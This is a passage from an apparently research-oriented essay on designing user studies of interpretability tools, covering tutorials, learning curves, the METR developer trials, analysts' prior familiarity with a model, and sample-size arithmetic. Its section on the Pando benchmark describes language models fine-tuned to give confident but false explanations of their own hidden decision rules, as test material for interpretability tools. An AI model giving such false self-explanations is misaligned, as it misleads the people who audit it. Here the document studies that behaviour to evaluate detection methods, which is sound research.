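The comments about difficulty are the study's most direct evidence about practice. PatchLens users more often struggled to operate the tool, while Transformer Explainer users more often struggled with the terminology. Trouble with an interface often goes away as people get used to it, and six PatchLens users (19%) volunteered that this had happened, compared with one Transformer Explainer user (3%). However, the two researchers who coded the comments independently agreed on this category no more than chance would predict (κ = 0.00), and they settled the cases by discussion. The figures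 are a reason to run a longer study of PatchLens, but they are weak evidence about what it would find.

### How other studies train their participants

Researchers who test tools on more experienced people often spend much of the session training them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested SAEfarer, a tool that ranks the features of a sparse autoencoder by how they relate to a text classifier's predictions and mistakes. For example, a user could look at the articles that activate each feature and rank the features by the share of those articles that are science articles the classifier mislabels as business news.

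The participants were five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability and already knew about sparse autoencoders. In two-hour video calls, the researchers reviewed the theory, gave a tutorial and let each student practise on an example model. The students then answered questions that checked whether they could use the tool and read its charts. After that, they spent 30 minutes exploring the model under study.

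Check questions help distinguish a poor tool from a misunderstood one. Misunderstanding can be common. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, very few data scientists could accurately explain the SHAP charts in front of them. After their training, the SAEfarer students mostly commented on the tool's limits. They wanted to see whole articles instead of short snippets, and some doubted the quality of the sparse autoencoders. Participants in the PatchLens pilot, by contrast, made many comments about finding the controls. Training may explain part of this difference, but the SAEfarer students were also specialists using a different tool.

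In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave 12 computer-science students a shorter introduction to a tool of the same kind. The user types a concept such as "plant", and ConceptViz finds features that seem to match it. The user can then test a feature on new text, or strengthen it and see how the model's output changes. All 12 had taken part in research on language models, and most understood sparse autoencoders well. Their 20 minutes of training included background, a demonstration and time to try the functions. They then spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 on a concept of their choice.

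The students gave ConceptViz average ratings between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on ten questions. The lowest average was for ease of learning, even though the students already knew the theory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not reflect the difficulties novices would have.

| Tool | Participants | Preparation | Main activity | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchLens (pilot) | 10 philosophy graduate students | Short introduction from an instructor | 2 hours with a worksheet | Usability scores, comments |
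| SAEfarer | 5 PhD students in the field | Tutorial, practice and check questions | 30 minutes of exploration | Interview comments |
| ConceptViz | 12 computer-science students | 20 minutes of training | 40 minutes, half on a set task | Ratings, interview comments |
| Weight of evidence | 10 machine-learning practitioners | Tutorial of about 40 minutes with check questions | Questions about a news classifier | Scored answers, interview comments |

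None of these four studies had a comparison condition, so they cannot be used to estimate how much a tool helps at any level of training. They are useful for finding design problems and for judging how long people need with a tool before a fair test can begin. For example, the philosophy students still did not find PatchLens easy after two hours with a worksheet.

### Why longer tutorials went with better answers

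The weight-of-evidence study is the only one of the four that relates training time to the quality of people's answers. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tested explanations based on the weight of evidence, a quantity from information theory. It is the logarithm of how much more likely a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, log[P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]. If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, it contributes log 2 in favour of flu. For a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories, the tool showed how strongly each feature of an article counted for or against a category.

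Ten practitioners with 1 to 20 years of experience worked through a tutorial before using the tool. Those who spent longer on the tutorial, including people with less machine-learning experience, tended to give more accurate and more thoughtful answers in the main study. All ten said they appreciated the tutorial, and one said they could not imagine doing the study without it.

This correlation does not show that more training makes people better at using the tool, though that may well be true. The participants decided for themselves how long to spend on the tutorial, and a careful person is likely to work slowly through both the tutorial and the later questions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues say that participants spent part of the extra time making their answers to the tutorial's own questions accurate and thorough. The same habit would improve answers in the main study even if the tutorial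 had taught nothing. The researchers also scored open-ended answers by whether they mentioned certain key points, so people who wrote more had more chances to mention them.

Extra time can also indicate confusion. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on prior class probabilities (how common each category is before the model processes an article). Seven of the ten struggled with this concept, and most ignored or misused it. If confused people generally take longer, the correlation could understate the benefit of training. Ten participants are too few to separate these explanations reliably, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues say the sample was too small for statistical analysis.

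Naqvi and colleagues found a similar pattern with SHAP. Novices spent a larger share of the session on the tutorial than experts did and scored slightly higher, but the researchers had not assigned tutorial time in this study either.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to a 10-minute or a 40-minute tutorial. It would also need groups who do the task without the tool, because a tutorial on probability might make people better at reasoning about a classifier whether or not they have the tool. Their scores would then rise even though the tool was no more useful.

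Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that a tutorial should be an integral part of any interpretability tool. This makes sense for designers, since users will normally receive the two together. It also means that two studies of the same tool are testing different products if one provides a good tutorial and the other a poor one. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a tutorial is scaffolding, the instructions and helper code that come with a tool.

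### Learning curves and the break-even point

A tutorial covers only the beginning of practice. To predict how someone will do after dozens of tasks, researchers need a learning curve, which relates performance to the amount of practice. A standard model for the time a person takes on their nth task is

T(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

Here a is the time the person would approach after unlimited practice, b is the extra time they need on the first task, and c determines how quickly that extra time shrinks. Psychologists call this the power law of practice.

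As an invented example, suppose an analyst's familiar method takes 30 minutes per task. A new tool takes 20 + 40/√n minutes on the nth task, so a = 20, b = 40 and c = ½. The first task takes 60 minutes, twice as long as with the old method. The new tool matches the old method at task 16, when it takes 20 + 40/√16 = 30 minutes. By task 100 it takes 24 minutes, a fifth less than the old method.

A study in which each person does three tasks would find an average of about 50 minutes with the tool and correctly conclude that it slows people down by two-thirds on those tasks. But a study of people who had already done 100 tasks would find that the same tool saves time.

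By task 16, a single task takes no longer with the tool than with the old method, but the analyst has spent about 107 minutes more in total than the old method would have taken. Later savings do not make up for this until task 53. An organisation that expects to investigate ten models would therefore lose time by adopting the tool, though better answers could justify the loss.

These predictions depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which psychologists dispute. The main alternative to the power law is an exponential, and the two differ in how fast people approach their limit, as *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* explains. On an exponential curve, people make the same proportion of their remaining improvement with each task, for example 20%. That proportion shrinks with practice on a power-law curve, so people keep improving for much longer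 but more and more slowly.

The following table compares the invented tool with another that starts at 60 minutes and has the same 20-minute limit, but whose time above that limit shrinks by a constant 29% per task.

| Task | Familiar method | New tool, power law | New tool, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 2 | 30 min | 48 min | 48 min |
| 5 | 30 min | 38 min | 30 min |
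| 16 | 30 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| 100 | 30 min | 24 min | 20 min |

The two curves are identical through the first two tasks, so more data on those tasks could not distinguish them, yet one breaks even at task 5 and the other at task 16. To find out whether a tool will eventually be worth using, researchers need to observe people for longer or start with people who have already practised.

The evidence for the power law came largely from averages over many people, and averaging can produce a power-law shape even when nobody follows one. If one analyst's extra time halves with every task and another's falls by 10%, both are learning exponentially. But their average extra time falls by 30% after the first task, 24% after the second and only about 10% after the eleventh. The fast learner soon has little extra time left to lose, so the later part of the average mostly reflects the slow learner.

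Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort compared exponential and power-law learning curves on 40 data sets from 475 people. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that the exponential described individual learning better in more than 80% of cases, while averaging the data favoured the power law.

Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, reached a different conclusion using a far larger data set: 25,280 learning curves from an online brain-training programme, each covering 500 attempts at a short cognitive task. A single power law fitted the averages almost perfectly, but several power laws joined together described individual curves better. Performance typically dropped briefly at each join and then rose above its earlier level, which Donner and Hardy interpret as people switching to a better strategy.

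Investigating a model is very different from playing a brain-training game that lasts about a minute, but similar strategy shifts seem likely. An analyst who stops reading every chart and starts testing hypotheses with the tool might well be slower for a few tasks. A study that ended then would record a decline in performance just as the analyst was about to improve.

Theory also suggests that learning curves will differ between kinds of work. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) models a learner who masters each situation by encountering it. If all situations are equally common, the share not yet mastered falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, it falls more slowly, as a power law, because the learner keeps running into unfamiliar cases. Model investigations seem closer to the power-law case, since a tool may behave predictably on ordinary prompts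 but occasionally produce odd results. Nobody appears to have measured this curve for interpretability tools.

Comparisons across practice levels can also mislead because people who practise a lot differ from people who stop. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* found that pupils' average accuracy on a musical pitch rose from 66% at the first attempt to 73% at the thirtieth. But only about 12% of the practice records continued that far, so part of the late rise could come from weaker or less interested pupils giving up. Following the same people throughout avoids this problem.

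### Crime analysts over three sessions

Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, tested a decision-support tool at the UK's National Crime Agency. The tool ranks past sexual offences by how likely they are to involve the same offender as a new case. It shows which of five features, such as geographical proximity, contributed to each ranking. Analysts can also open a matrix comparing the offender's behaviour across crimes, similar to the matrices they already made by hand.

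In a study by Woodhams and colleagues, six analysts attended a workshop about the tool and received written instructions. They then used it on up to three real crime series in separate sessions and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Their usability ratings rose with each session although the tool had not changed, so a single-session study would have reported lower ratings. The researchers attribute the rise to growing familiarity and comfort.

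Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but there are others. Everyone worked on the cases in the same order, and the first case was the most complex, so the tool may have seemed easier because the later cases were simpler. Two of the six analysts missed the third session. If they had given lower ratings than their colleagues, the average would have risen even if no one's ratings changed. Woodhams and colleagues list learning and the fixed order as threats to validity.

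They also report that analysts kept the matrix open for an average of 2.52 minutes per viewing in the first session, 1.67 in the second and 1.59 in the third. Since the second and third cases were about equally complex, they take the last decrease as a likely sign of familiarity. But readers can repeat this calculation from the table of individual results only for the four analysts who completed all three sessions.

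| Average time per viewing | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All analysts present | 2.52 min | 1.67 min | 1.59 min |
| The four who did every session | 2.25 min | 1.22 min | 1.59 min |

For these four, viewings got longer between the second and third sessions. The reported decrease occurred because an analyst who tended to keep the matrix open for a long time had left. Much of the earlier decrease, between the first and second sessions, came from one person, who kept the matrix open for a total of 47 minutes in the first session and then hardly used it again. Four of the six analysts had slightly longer viewings in the second session than in the first. The viewing times are therefore poor evidence that the analysts were getting faster.

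Shorter viewings would have been ambiguous anyway, because an analyst may close the matrix sooner after reading it more efficiently or after deciding it is not worth reading. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to measure how often analysts found the linked crimes with and without the tool. The study relied on ratings, observation, and eye and mouse tracking. Ratings were high for ease of use and learning but mixed for usefulness, so becoming comfortable with the tool did not necessarily mean finding it valuable.

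### Developers with AI coding tools

Research on AI coding tools has come closer to measuring how useful a tool is at different levels of practice. These tools write and edit software, so the comparison with interpretability tools is limited, but studies of both must separate the tool's effect from that of the user's experience.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

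The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Current tools are far more capable, so the 19% figure is weak evidence of how AI affects programming today, but the trial's analysis of practice is still useful.

Lack of practice was an obvious candidate for explaining the slowdown, because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Everyone had received basic training, which included a check that they could get Cursor to edit their own code and undo changes. Becker and colleagues looked for learning effects in several ways:

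- Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who had not.
- Leaving out each person's first tasks with AI, up to the first eight, made little difference.
- There was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of Cursor use.

The original analysis found that AI made tasks about 25% faster after more than 50 hours of Cursor use, but this result came from one developer. It attracts attention because it looks like the late part of a learning curve, when a tool begins to help. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their own experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the most experienced group moves its estimated speedup to roughly zero.

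The trial provides some evidence against a quick learning effect, but it could not rule out a slow one. Each group had so few developers that a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected. Hours of experience were not randomly assigned, so comparing experienced with inexperienced users has the same weakness as comparing long with short tutorials.

Becker and colleagues also raise the possibility that people's ability to work without AI may decline as they rely on it, which could happen with any tool. The tool's value, measured as the difference between performance with and without it, would then rise even if people were no better at using it. In the invented example above, suppose the analyst's familiar method slowed from 30 to 35 minutes from disuse. The new tool would overtake it at task 8 instead of task 16, with no change in the tool or in the analyst's skill with it. Researchers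 who tracked only the gap between the two conditions would mistake this for learning, so they need to report performance in each condition separately.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. For those ten, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

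The ten returning developers' change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup is weak evidence that experience helped, because the AI tools had also improved, they were only part of the original group, and the new interval is consistent with no effect. Comparing returning and new developers is a slightly better test of experience, because both groups worked in the same period. However, the new recruits came from a wider range of projects, and the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

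METR considers the new results unreliable because many developers had become so used to AI that they did not want to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The study was therefore missing many of the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also discouraged people from taking part.

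Researchers can ask people how much a tool helps them without running a condition that lacks the tool. Respondents to a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The rise is consistent with both tools and users improving, but the developers in the first trial had also reported a benefit while AI was slowing them down. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew about that result.

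The same difficulty could arise with interpretability tools. The most practised users can best show how useful a tool is after the learning period, but they may also be the least willing to give it up for half of their tasks. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. Fixed tasks would suit interpretability studies, because researchers can prepare target models with known answers and ask practised analysts to work without the tool for an afternoon instead of several months.

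## Studies of what analysts already know about the target model

People who practise with a tool also learn about the model they practise on. This familiarity with the model can make the tool either more or less useful.

Analysts who already know the target model may have less to gain from an interpretability tool. If an analyst can already predict 90% of a shop chatbot's refusals, a tool can add at most 10 percentage points, compared with 40 for a newcomer who predicts 60%.

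Knowing the target model can also help the analyst recognise unusual tool outputs. For example, a sparse autoencoder might show a feature for medical advice becoming active during a question about shipping. A newcomer might assume that this is normal, but an analyst who knows that the chatbot has never mentioned medicine in such a conversation would have a reason to investigate.

### Learning a model by watching its answers

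Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, compared two ways of making a model predictable to people, showing them its answers and showing them explanations. The model answered questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?" It had regular quirks; for example, it might name the main colour of the whole picture when asked about the colour of a small object.

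The researchers recruited 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During training, some received feedback after every prediction. Some also saw one of three explanations: the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of the words and image regions it attended to, or Grad-CAM, a heatmap of the regions behind its top answer.

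| | Predicting whether the model is right | Predicting its exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | 58.3% (always say it is right) | 31.4% (always give its commonest answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Everyone made 100 predictions, so extra practice at the task does not explain the benefit of feedback. About 10 of the 30 points gained on exact answers could come from learning the model's most common answer to each question. To gain the other 20, people had to learn something about how the model's answers varied with the image. For example, they noticed that the model was bad at counting and judged the number of people from the general layout of the scene.

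Explanations made no significant difference, whether or not people had feedback. Familiarity with the model therefore does little to account for why the explanations didn't help, because the people without feedback were unfamiliar with it and had plenty of room to improve. The confidence chart probably contained little useful information. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures from the chart's five numbers, and it reached only 61.4%, compared with 81% when given the probabilities of all 1,000 possible answers. The study could also have missed a modest benefit, because its 280 workers were spread over two tasks and several conditions.

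People can also learn about a model from a written description of its weaknesses. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's failure patterns had not made them more accurate when they worked with it. In their own user study, teaching helped people anticipate when the model would fail, but this benefit did not appear in the joint accuracy of person and model. Someone who rightly distrusts the model on a maths problem may not be able to solve it themselves. A study that measured only joint accuracy would miss what such a person had learned, whether from a lesson or from an interpretability tool.

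In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) by contrast designed a task in which prior knowledge was useless. A simulated AI sorted artificial curves into two classes, and highlighting was meant to show which part of each curve had decided the result. The 200 participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. They were randomly assigned to four groups, in which the highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

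Participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. People who know nothing about a model have the most to gain from an explanation, but many still gain little. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so researchers measuring an analyst's familiarity with a model should ask for predictions as well as descriptions.

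### Knowing what to look for

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that knowledge of the model can make a tool more useful. A spurious correlation is a shortcut that a model learns from its training data. For example, if all the X-rays of young children in the data carry a hospital's tag, a model may learn to estimate age from the tag instead of the bones.

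In one study, 200 people assessed classifiers of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend them for use. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants which shortcuts the models might have learned. The study covered three tools and a control condition that showed only the model's predictions. One tool was SmoothGrad, an attribution method, and another ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. The third, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes.

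None of the tools helped people who had not been told about the shortcuts. Only TCAV helped those who had been told, and only with shortcuts that were visible in the image. Prior knowledge matters partly because analysts must think of a concept, such as stripes, before they can test for it with TCAV, and an attribution map can highlight a hospital tag only on an image that has one. Analysts' suspicions therefore affect which outputs they see, as well as how they interpret them.

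The evidence for this second effect is limited, since two of the three tools did not help even the informed group. The hint was also accurate, whereas analysts who know a model from experience may spend their time testing wrong suspicions.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), used information theory to measure what such explanations contain. It reported that they contain a significant amount of information about shortcuts, even when nobody knows of the shortcuts in advance. The two findings are compatible because a tool's output can contain information that people can't extract. Knowing what the output looks like for a healthy model might help people extract it, though neither study tested this.

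### First impressions of a model

Two analysts can see the same outputs from a model and form different opinions of it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label from a simulated classifier and a map of the image regions that supposedly led to that label. Of the 40 labels, 19 were correct. About half the participants had studied entomology for at least a year. Some saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the errors first.

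The order in which participants saw correct labels and errors had a strong effect on the experts' trust but no significant effect on the novices'. Among the 28 experts who saw correct labels first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell, as it should have. Of the 27 who saw errors first, only 8 reported that their trust rose when the classifier improved, and 11 said they never trusted it. One noticed the improvement but had already found the mistakes "too scandalous". Novices trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy in either order.

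Experts could recognize wrong labels that novices often missed, so they learned a good deal about the classifier from the 40 outputs both groups saw, while novices learned very little. Analysts with equal exposure to a model are therefore not necessarily equally familiar with it.

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations counteract first impressions. They asked 110 students to use a video search system to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Some rules involved things the system detected well, such as carrots, and others involved things it detected badly, such as pineapples. The researchers varied which rules came first and whether the system explained its results.

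Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes, which the researchers attribute to relying on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it did well and reported using the explanations less. Early experience with a model can therefore change how much people use a tool, which changes the tool's measured value.

The paper describes the strengths-first group as having a more accurate understanding of the system, but only their estimates of its strengths were more accurate. The groups did not differ significantly in judging its weaknesses or predicting its output. Students who had explanations predicted the output correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those without, where guessing would give 50%. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the reported figures, runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely.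 Students with explanations were still more confident in their predictions.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test, which was much larger than the earlier ones and found much less. Across two experiments, 713 participants saw blurred photographs with a box where a fictitious model had supposedly found a face, and either accepted the box or moved it.

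In the first experiment, the model placed 60% of the boxes correctly overall in each of three groups, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% in one group, stayed constant in another and fell from 80% to 40% in the third. The groups' average ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were nearly identical, at 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 out of 7. Order had its clearest effect on difficult images where the model had misplaced the box. On these images, people who had seen more errors early chose positions that overlapped with the model's box by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

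In the second experiment, the model's accuracy differed between groups in an initial session. The researchers then told participants that the model had been updated and gave everyone an identical second session. The first session had no detectable effect on trust in the model or agreement with it.

These experiments do not directly replicate the insect study. Almost anyone can find a face, so the participants were closer to the insect experts, whose trust did depend on order. But correct and incorrect boxes were mixed throughout, whereas the insect study put all the errors at one end. The results suggest that first impressions matter a lot when errors are grouped this way but only a little when they are mixed in. Researchers can probably avoid most of the problem by first showing analysts a mixture of the model's successes and failures.

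### Pando

Researchers can't easily determine exactly what a person knows about a model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what analysts knew by using AI predictors as the analysts and building the target models themselves. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, a model might report a policy violation when oversight was low, logging was off and estimated risk was above 70.

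A third of the models learned to explain their rule faithfully. Another third learned to give a confident but false explanation that cited unrelated fields, and the rest were not trained to give explanations.

The AI predictor, GPT-5.1, received ten inputs with the target model's answers and tried to infer the rule. A second AI model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. In most conditions, the predictor also received either the target model's own explanation or the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs. The researchers obtained the explanation by starting the target model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". Gradient-based tools estimate how sensitive the answer is to each field. Relevance patching (RelP) refines this method, and circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another.

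| Information besides the ten examples | Models with no explanation training | Models that explain faithfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
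| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the target model's explanations of itself were faithful, no internal tool did better than asking the model directly. When they were not, the two gradient-based tools improved scores by roughly 3 to 5 points over the examples alone, and the other tools gave no reliable benefit.

Each predictor received only one extra source, however, so none that used RelP had also asked the model to explain itself. The comparison shows that asking worked at least as well as RelP, but not how much RelP would add for an analyst who had already asked, as analysts usually have.

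The number of examples controls how familiar the predictor is with the target model. For models that gave no explanation or a false one, RelP added about 10 points with three examples and 4 or 5 with ten, and the gain shrank further as the number rose towards 50. It shrank even though the predictor received more RelP output along with the extra examples. This is the cleanest demonstration of the first effect, because the tool, the analyst and the target models stayed the same.

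Pando also provides slight evidence of the second effect. For models without explanation training, RelP raised the predictor's score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6 to 78.4. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points, partly because the predictor also needed the thresholds, which were often unclear from ten examples. An analyst who knew from earlier work that risk mattered only above 70 could have made better use of the same output.

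Knowledge of this kind would probably not make the weaker tools much more useful. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation in field scores depended on which field was being scored. Whether the field belonged to the rule accounted for only another 2%, compared with 56% for RelP. An analyst who knew the usual logit-lens pattern could subtract it, but little useful information would remain. An AI research agent tried 78 ways of improving the predictor over about 25 hours and beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points.

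The hidden rules were arbitrary, so general knowledge helped the predictor little. It can help a lot on ordinary tasks, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, including one that inferred people's professions from their biographies. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 70% when they had the task description and class names but none of the classifier's answers.

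The researchers chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the language model had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors. A language model can thus predict some of the errors of a target model it has never encountered, because the same cases are difficult for both.

Explanations helped three of the four predictors only slightly and did not help the fourth. The gains were clearest on a dataset with easily confused emotions, where predictors did worse without explanations. This fits the first effect, though Poché and colleagues note that it does not prove the predictors ignored the explanations elsewhere.

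To remove the prior knowledge, the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". The highest score then went to a dummy explanation that revealed which label stood for which class but contained no information about how the classifier worked.

### An upper limit on the tool's contribution

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of a model's yes-or-no answers:

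Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- D is the set of inputs and answers that the analyst has already seen.
- V is the model's own explanation, if the analyst has asked for one.
- W is the tool's output.
- X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it.
- Acc\* is the best accuracy that any method of prediction could achieve on new inputs, given the information in brackets.
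- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information: how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X.

The proof starts from an ideal predictor, which calculates the probability of a "yes" and chooses the more likely answer. A tool can improve the predictor's accuracy only by shifting that probability, so the average gain cannot exceed the average shift. Pinsker's inequality limits the shift to the square root of half the information.

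Information here is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.693 nats. To raise accuracy by 5 percentage points, a tool must supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a coin toss. The limit therefore allows a sizeable gain when a tool provides even a little new information, but no gain when it provides none.

If the analyst has prior knowledge of the model, K, in addition to D, the limit becomes √(½ · I(Y; W | D, K, V, X)). If K is enough to predict every answer, the tool can add no information and the limit is zero. More generally, the information the tool supplies cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about Y, and on average prior knowledge can only reduce that uncertainty.

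But the limit can also rise, because K can make W more informative. In an invented example, a tool shows whether a feature is on or off, and the feature is on for half of all requests. The model refuses requests in one state and answers them in the other. To an analyst without prior knowledge, either state is equally likely to be the one that leads to refusal.

| What the analyst knows | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Tool value |
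|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Which state leads to refusal | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Which requests the model will refuse | 100% | 100% | 0 |

For the newcomer, the tool's output provides no information about refusals. For the second analyst, it provides 0.693 nats, as much as the result of a fair coin toss, and the limit rises from zero to 59 points. The third analyst already knows so much that the tool is redundant. A tool's value can therefore rise with familiarity with the model and then fall, so a study that compared only newcomers with people who knew the model perfectly would miss the analysts who benefit most.

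The limit applies to ideal predictors, but real analysts overlook patterns in what they have already seen. A chart that only rearranges D adds no information, so its limit is zero, but it could still help a person a great deal. A limit of zero is therefore no reason to dismiss a tool that helps people in practice. The formula is more useful for working out why a tool helped. If the tool's output contained nothing new about the model, the benefit must have come from the presentation.

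### Choosing new or familiar analysts

Comparisons between tools are cleaner when analysts are new to the model, because researchers can control what each analyst sees and nobody starts with an unknown advantage. But such studies need more participants. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a new worker for every task, because familiarity with the model "would leak over" into another task. The problem is worse when a model has a single hidden behaviour, because an analyst who has found it cannot search for it afresh with another tool.

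Analysts who already know the model are often more like the people who would examine it in practice. A company's safety staff may have used a model for months before they examine it with a new tool. A study of newcomers would overestimate the tool's value to these staff if they already knew most of what it revealed, and underestimate it if their knowledge helped them interpret the output. Outside auditors who have a week to examine an unfamiliar model are closer to newcomers, so a study of newcomers represents them more realistically and also keeps prior knowledge of the model from confounding the results.

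Researchers could measure both effects by assigning familiarity at random. Half of the analysts would first practice predicting the model's answers with feedback, and half of each group would then get the tool. Detecting a difference in the tool's benefit between the two groups would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. An hour of practice with feedback is also a poor substitute for months of using the model.

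An option that takes less work is to recruit the kind of analyst who will use the tool and have each of them predict a few dozen of the model's answers before they see the tool. Readers could then tell how well the participants knew the model and judge whether their own analysts know it better or worse.

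## Within-subject and between-subject designs compared

Studies with specialist analysts often have fewer than two dozen participants. Whether that is enough depends largely on whether each analyst uses one tool (a between-subject design) or several (a within-subject design). A within-subject design compares analysts with themselves, which can cut the number needed by four-fifths, but it can also introduce a bias that adding analysts does not reduce.

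### Why within-subject studies need fewer analysts

Suppose N analysts take part in a study that compares a tool with a baseline, such as working without the tool, and that scores in each condition have a standard deviation of σ. In a between-subject study, half of the analysts use the tool and the other half use the baseline. The mean of N/2 scores has a variance of σ²/(N/2), or 2σ²/N. The estimated tool value is the difference between two such means. The groups are independent, so their variances add up:

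Between-subject variance = 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

In a within-subject study, all N analysts have a score in both conditions. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores, which is high if the people who do well with the tool are mostly the people who do well without it. The difference between one analyst's scores has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over N analysts gives:

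Within-subject variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

As an example, let σ be 17 percentage points, about the spread in the SHAP sessions with the Titanic data, and let the tool truly add 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be 2.80 times the standard error. The standard error can therefore be at most 3.57 points, and the variance at most 12.74. A between-subject study needs 4 × 17²/12.74 ≈ 91 analysts, or 92 in two equal groups. With ρ = 0.6, a within-subject study needs 2 × 17² × 0.4/12.74 ≈ 18.1, so 19 analysts. (Exact small-sample calculations add about two people to each figure.)

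This comparison slightly favors the within-subject design because its analysts each work two sessions instead of one. If the between-subject analysts also worked two sessions, both in the same condition, the variance would be 2σ²(1 + ρ)/N.

| Correlation between an analyst's scores | Within-subject | Between-subject, two sessions each | Between-subject, one session each |
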